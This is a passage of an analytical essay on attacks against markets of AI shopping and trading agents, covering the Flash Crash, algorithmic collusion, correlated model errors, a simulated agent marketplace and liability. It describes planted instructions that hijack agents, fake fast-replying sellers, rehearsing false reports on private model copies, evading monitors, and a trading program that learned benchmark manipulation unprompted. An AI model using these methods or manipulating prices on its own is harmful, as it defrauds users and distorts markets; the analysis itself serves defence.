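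By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

The damage had already spread to individual shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the fall.

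The high-frequency traders who passed the contracts along mostly behaved as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that these traders responded to falling prices in much the same way. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. In the abstract of a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues write that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The slower traders whom the paper calls market makers did change their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues blur this difference by describing all the automated systems as caught in a loop of trading and withdrawal.

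Researchers still disagree about the trigger. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, while a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that type. The official report attributes the crash to a combination of causes. A passage from it, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warns that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. It adds that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market has enough buyers, though the fund's program had in effect treated it as one.

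The crash is good evidence that programs working as designed can turn one trader's order into a market-wide failure within minutes. It is much weaker evidence for the attack that Franklin and colleagues derive from it, in which someone starts a cascade by planting "a single, carefully calibrated piece of information", such as a fabricated financial report. According to the official report, the crash began with an ordinary hedge, not an attempt to crash the market. The fund also moved prices by selling contracts worth about $1.9 billion in 13 minutes, while an attacker with a false report would have to persuade others to sell.

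The programs of 2010 also differed from language-model agents. The fund's program followed a numerical rule and could not have read a financial report. An agent that reads news gives an attacker a new way to start a cascade, but it might also check a report against other sources or decide that a price has fallen too far. The events of 2010 don't show which effect would be stronger.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

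Tacit collusion means competitors keep their prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two online shops sell the same printer, and each uses a program that resets its price every day. If both charge £120, each earns £100 a day. A shop that cuts its price to £110 takes most of the customers and earns £180 that day. But the other shop's program responds by cutting its own price for good, and from then on each shop earns only £40 a day.

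Whether a price cut pays depends on how much weight a program gives future profit. Let *d* be the value today of £1 earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worth 100 / (1 − *d*), and cutting it is worth 180 + 40*d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping it high is worth more whenever *d* is above about 0.57. For a shop that reprices daily, tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's, so both programs do best by leaving the price at £120. Economists call the programs' approach a trigger strategy, because one price cut triggers the punishment.

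Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) studied whether programs can learn such strategies by themselves. According to Franklin and colleagues, both studies found that independent programs readily learned to charge more than the competitive price. The programs kept prices high with learned trigger strategies, without exchanging messages.

No outsider was involved in this result, so it is evidence that collusion can arise by itself, not that an attacker can cause it. An attacker would have to add something, such as a signal that helps the programs coordinate. In the example, many prices between the competitive one and £120 might hold if both shops adopted them, so the shops' programs have to settle on the same one. One may try £115 while the other tries £120, and each may mistake the other's price for a cut that deserves punishment. A public signal, which game theorists call a correlation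 device, could solve this. If both programs have learned to charge £120 whenever a published index of printer demand is above 70, then whoever controls the index can decide when they raise prices.

Franklin and colleagues cite theoretical work to argue that a more precise and frequent signal makes it easier for sellers to collude. They suggest that an attacker could use a manipulated demand index, or a particular pattern of prices on a leading platform, as this signal while keeping plausible deniability. An investigator would find no messages between the sellers, and each seller could truthfully say it was responding to public data.

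To establish that an outsider caused the collusion, researchers would have to compare prices with and without the planted signal. If the two programs settle at £118 when left alone and at £120 when someone manipulates the index, the manipulation raised the price by only £2. Franklin and colleagues report no experiment that makes this comparison. A random index would also be a useful control, because sellers might raise their prices in response to any shared number. In that case, the attacker would need to control the number's timing but not its content.

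The attacker also needs a motive. Higher printer prices benefit the shops, so an outsider gains only if they own part of a shop or have bet on its shares. The index is therefore most likely to be manipulated by a seller, or by a platform that takes a percentage of each sale. A seller who did this would be deliberately organising the collusion, even if the other sellers' programs only responded to what looked like ordinary market data.

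Applying the pricing studies to language models also relies on analogy. A program that starts with no knowledge of markets must learn by trial and error that price cuts lead to punishment, whereas a language model has read about price wars and may keep its prices high from the first day. It may also ignore an index that has no obvious connection with its costs, or follow its developer's instruction to compete. Evidence that language models collude when left alone would make high prices a more serious danger, but it would not show that an outsider can start and stop the collusion.

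The buyers lose money, even if their own agents never encounter the planted signal. The bookkeeper's assistant could compare every shop correctly, resist every hidden instruction and still recommend a printer at £120, because no shop sells it for less.

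## Would markets of agents change which attacks matter?

Most of the evidence on congestion, cascades and collusion comes from drivers, traders and pricing programs, not from language-model agents. Franklin and colleagues expect systemic attacks to become practical as agents start doing business with one another. All five of them also worked on *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which describes such a market in more detail, so the two papers are not independent support for the argument. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, raise many of the same concerns. Taken together, the three papers suggest an argument with five premises:

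- Agents will trade with other agents on a large scale.
- Many of them will run on the same few models.
- They will act faster than people can review.
- Anyone will be able to create new identities for agents cheaply.
- More money will pass through agents.

If all of this happens, one false signal could make thousands of agents act before anyone could step in, and the attacker could gain enough to justify the effort. But different attacks depend on different conditions. A congestion attack needs agents that respond alike, and a seller who poses as fifty sellers needs cheap identities. Ordinary hijacking becomes more profitable as soon as agents handle more money, even if none of the other conditions is met.

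### How much do agents buy?

*The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) lists launches of systems that let agents buy things by Stripe, Perplexity, Amazon, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa between November 2024 and April 2025 alone. Some of these agents do less than the announcements suggest. With Amazon's "Buy for Me", the customer completes the purchase in Amazon's app while the agent works through another shop's checkout. Vorniceanu cites the research company Forrester, which wrote in late 2025 that payments started and completed by an agent without a person's intervention did not yet exist.

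Reported volumes of purchases by agents are small. In December 2025, Visa counted "hundreds" in controlled pilots and predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. In June 2026, Karan Katyal of the payment company Adyen still described the industry as barely above zero, in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). The headline of PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) indicates that Visa's chief executive took a similar view in September.

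The largest figure is eMarketer's forecast, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail purchases in 2026, or about $4 per person in the country. Digiday's figures for later years are inconsistent, so the forecast is at best a rough guide. Agents also buy digital services with cryptocurrency. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes this use as growing, but growth alone doesn't establish the market's size.

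An agent that buys headphones from an ordinary online shop also isn't trading with another agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have designed current shopping and customer-service agents to represent one side of a sale, on the assumption that the other side isn't an agent. The premise that agents will trade with each other at scale is therefore still a prediction.

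People have adopted AI for choosing products faster than for paying for them, and this already affects which attacks matter. An agent that only gives advice can't spend its user's money, but a seller can still slant the advice. Digiday cites a Gartner survey in which 61% of senior marketers had adapted their content to make it easier for machines to interpret, and 39% had tailored product information, prices or offers to machines' decisions. Only 30% had designed interfaces or workflows for agents to buy through. Most of this is presumably honest marketing, but it gives sellers practice in influencing agents. Slanted content could become a common problem long before agents trade with one another.

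### Do agents on the same model make the same mistakes?

Hammond and colleagues argue that a few similar models will probably run most agents, because only well-funded companies can afford to build leading models. They also note that newer developers have built competitive models more cheaply, which could weaken this premise. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Toups and colleagues on how similar models are, but that paper is too old to be evidence about today's models.

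Similarity between agents can make an attack that must deceive many of them at once more likely to succeed, even though it doesn't change the average number deceived. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of believing a false report. On average, 100 will believe it, however similar they are. If they err independently, the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If they all respond identically, there is a 10% chance that all of them will believe it and a 90% chance that none will. An attacker who needs half the market to move at once therefore has a realistic chance only if the agents are similar. A thief who robs agents one at a time can expect the same takings whether or not they are similar.

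Using several models helps if the models make different mistakes. If five independent models each run 200 of the agents, the chance that more than half of the agents believe the report falls from 10% to about 0.9%. However, an attacker can raise a 10% chance to near certainty by trying many false reports on a private copy of the same assistant and publishing only one that works. With five independent models, the report would have to work on at least three of them.

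Real models don't make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It leaves out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. It reports that errors are substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models.

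Some of that agreement may have nothing to do with how the models were built. One wrong answer may be more tempting than the others. The answer key may also contain mistakes. If so, the best models would agree on the correct answer, and the study would count that as a shared error. Answering a quiz is also very different from deciding what to buy, so the finding may not apply to purchases.

In some experiments, models behaved quite differently. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents repeatedly chose between helping the group and helping themselves. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The hijacking competition described earlier gave a mixed result. Attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others, but attacks that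 beat one weaker model never worked on the most resistant one.

Two agents on the same model may also act differently because they have different goals, data and tools. After a false notice that Harlow Paper is about to close, the bookkeeper's assistant may see that the firm has six months' supply and do nothing. Another firm's assistant may need approval before it can order. These differences are a good reason to doubt that all agents would react the same way, but a congestion attack may need only a minority of them, as in the earlier example of two roads.

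### What happened when agents traded with one another?

Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which both buyers and sellers have agents. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays. The team invented all the customers and businesses, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses in one market. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The benefit to the customer was

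*U* = *VF* − *P*

Here *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. *V* is how much having every requirement met is worth to the customer, which the team set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, *V* is $40, so a customer whose agent pays $20 gains $20 if everything is right and loses $20 if the outdoor seating is missing.

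To test manipulation, the researchers changed how businesses described themselves by adding invented awards, invented customer reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or either a basic or a stronger form of planted instructions. They counted how many payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible 3.0.

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics. Agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, and manipulating businesses typically averaged less than 1.0 payment. The exception was Gemini in the restaurant market, where the average was 1.6 with the stronger planted instructions. Agents on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulator in response to planted instructions. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the small models.

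These were familiar attacks in a new setting, since each targeted an individual agent's choice of business. They don't show whether an attacker could make the whole market fail.

The experiments also revealed a weakness that depends on the market itself. Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, although it had resisted all the manipulation. Bansal and colleagues say that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in one of their own results, where agents on GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Every model they tested favoured the first offer, so using models from several developers would not remove the problem.

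Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to do very little reasoning, which may partly explain its decline. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

A dishonest seller might exploit both weaknesses without planting any instructions, by registering hundreds of fake businesses that reply instantly. The researchers didn't test this attack, but it is plausible where agents trade in a market and identities are easy to create. The market's operator could make it harder by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them together in random order. That might work well with the best models, which showed almost no preference for a business's position in search results.

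The simulated market was simpler than a real one. Agents had no earlier purchases to learn from, so a business could cheat a customer without losing later sales. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more willing to wait for a second offer.

### Will people have time to intervene?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that people often won't be able to supervise agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They expect personal assistants to negotiate with one another at increasing speeds, much as automated traders compete in financial markets.

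In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they wouldn't do it at all. But 62% of early adopters said they would allow it. These answers may not predict what people will do once checking every order becomes tedious.

A congestion attack needs many agents to act almost at once, so even careless human review can help prevent one by spreading out the agents' actions. If Harlow's 2,000 customers approve their assistants' orders at different times during the day, the second supplier can raise its price or announce a shortage before most of the orders arrive.

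A false report may also change as it passes between agents. In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. It answered about 96% correctly at first, but less than 60% after eight rewrites. An attacker would probably do better to publish a false report where every agent can read the original than to rely on agents to pass it on.

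### Can the rules of a market stop these attacks?

Payment companies have begun to check agents' identities. Mastercard requires agents to register before using its network, as Vorniceanu reports, and Visa has introduced a protocol to help shops distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots. These checks establish which agent is buying but not whose instructions it is following, so the bookkeeper's assistant will still pass them if the stranger hijacks it.

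Identity checks are more useful against sellers who pose as many businesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could give a seller's agent signed credentials for its completed sales, which a buyer's agent could verify before ordering. A dishonest seller could still build up a record by trading with his own fake customers. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss proof of personhood, which links an account to a unique person, for example through an iris scan. They suggest requiring it only for some activities, and describe identities that disposable agents could use without registration. Identities could therefore be much easier to get in some parts of a market than in others.

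Deposits make fake identities more expensive. Suppose a seller can gain $100 by cheating but has a 25% chance of being caught, in which case he gets nothing and loses his deposit. Before counting the lost deposit, cheating earns him $75 on average, so the deposit has to be more than $300 to make cheating unprofitable. If he can cheat ten customers before anyone notices, $300 is far too little. A larger deposit would deter him, but it would also keep out honest small businesses.

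Spending limits work better against theft than against congestion. According to Digiday, Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, which limits how much a hijacked agent can lose. But if a million agents with a $200 limit all order from the same supplier, they can place $200 million of orders.

A trading halt can interrupt the stampede, as the five-second pause did during the Flash Crash. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated monitors that freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold a suspicious payment, and pass the hardest cases to people. Attackers will adapt to such monitors, but adapting can weaken their attacks. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Wellman in which spoofers, who mislead other traders about demand, could change their behaviour to evade better detectors, but their spoofing then became less effective.

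Shared safeguards can also become common points of failure. An attacker who steals the key a marketplace uses to sign its credentials could make any number of fake sellers look genuine. An attacker who learns what triggers a freeze could cause one to stop a rival's agents from trading or to shut down the market. If the monitors run on the same model as the agents, a false report that fools the agents may fool the monitors too.

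Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour, releasing updates gradually and giving extra protection to systems that many others depend on. But variety can also create a weakness. If a market accepts credentials from twenty issuers, an attacker needs to deceive only the most careless one.

Separate markets would limit how far a failure could spread. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site, so agents may trade in several closed markets instead of one open one. Tomašev and colleagues see advantages in partly isolating agents' trade from the rest of the economy, but warn that agents confined to closed platforms would be much less useful.

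### More money for familiar attacks

Markets of agents might mainly make existing attacks more profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 shopping agents read a malicious page in a year, 0.5% of them obey it, and each of those loses $100. The attacker makes $50,000. If people later trust their agents with ten times as much money, the same page could bring in $500,000 without a new technique.

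Profiting from market manipulation is harder. If a false report raises a price by 2%, an attacker must already own $2.5 million of the product to gain $50,000. The purchase may also leave a record that investigators can trace. Tomašev and colleagues themselves describe traps that trick agents into unauthorised spending as a growing means of financial fraud, which is a prediction about hijacking.

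There are exceptions. A hostile government or a competitor might want to disrupt a market without profiting directly, and borrowed money would let an attacker take a larger position. Fake sellers could also profit from agents' haste without owning anything in advance. Manipulation may not need a human to plan it. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading program, trained only to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. That program wasn't a language model, but a company might similarly deploy an agent that manipulates prices without being told to.

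Current evidence supports the prediction of more hijacking much better than the prediction of attacks on whole markets. Hijacking already works against many agents, and more money at stake would be enough to make it more attractive. Market-wide attacks also depend on agents trading at a scale they haven't yet reached.

### Who pays when an attacker tricks an agent?

If a planted instruction leads the bookkeeper's assistant to pay a stranger £2,000, the thief should return the money, but nobody may ever find him. Franklin and colleagues say the law has yet to settle how to divide liability for a compromised agent's financial crime between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. Vorniceanu also wrote in January 2026 that the industry still had to work out liability rules.

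Suppose a bookkeeper allows her AI assistant to pay suppliers, and it pays a stranger she didn't choose to pay. It is hard to decide whether she authorised that payment. A secure record could prove that the payment came from her assistant, but it wouldn't settle whether she is responsible for it.

The cause of the harm may also be hard to establish. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a fault in the model, a fault in the surrounding software, an attack by another agent and a failed safeguard. They suggest that who is liable may depend on the cause and on whether anyone can prove it. If the assistant acted on a false memory from an email that someone deleted months ago, little evidence may remain.

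Whoever bears the loss has the most reason to prevent it, but none of the candidates controls every part of the attack.

| Who bears the loss | What they would have reason to do | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Set low limits and check payments | How well the model resists planted instructions |
| The company that runs the agent | Restrict its tools and monitor its actions | What strangers write |
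| The model's developer | Train the model against attacks | How much access others give the agent |
| The payment company | Delay or question unusual payments | What the agent reads |
| The website's owner | Remove planted content | How visiting agents respond to it |

Developers have less reason to pay for better protection if users bear every loss, but refunding every loss gives users less reason to set sensible limits. As a compromise, the user could pay for losses up to a limit they chose, and the company that runs the agent could pay the rest. The company would then have a reason to make sure the limit works.

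Liability is harder to assign when many agents cause a loss together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This could work for an orchestrator and its helpers, which belong to the same firm. It fits the case of Harlow's 2,000 customers poorly, because their assistants never coordinated and each made a reasonable decision based on the false notice.

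If nobody can find the person who published the notice, Harlow probably bears the loss, although it had no control over the customers' assistants. The customers have little reason to consider Harlow's risk when they choose a model. Each of them benefits from picking the most accurate one, but if they all pick it, their assistants will be more likely to treat the same false notice as true.
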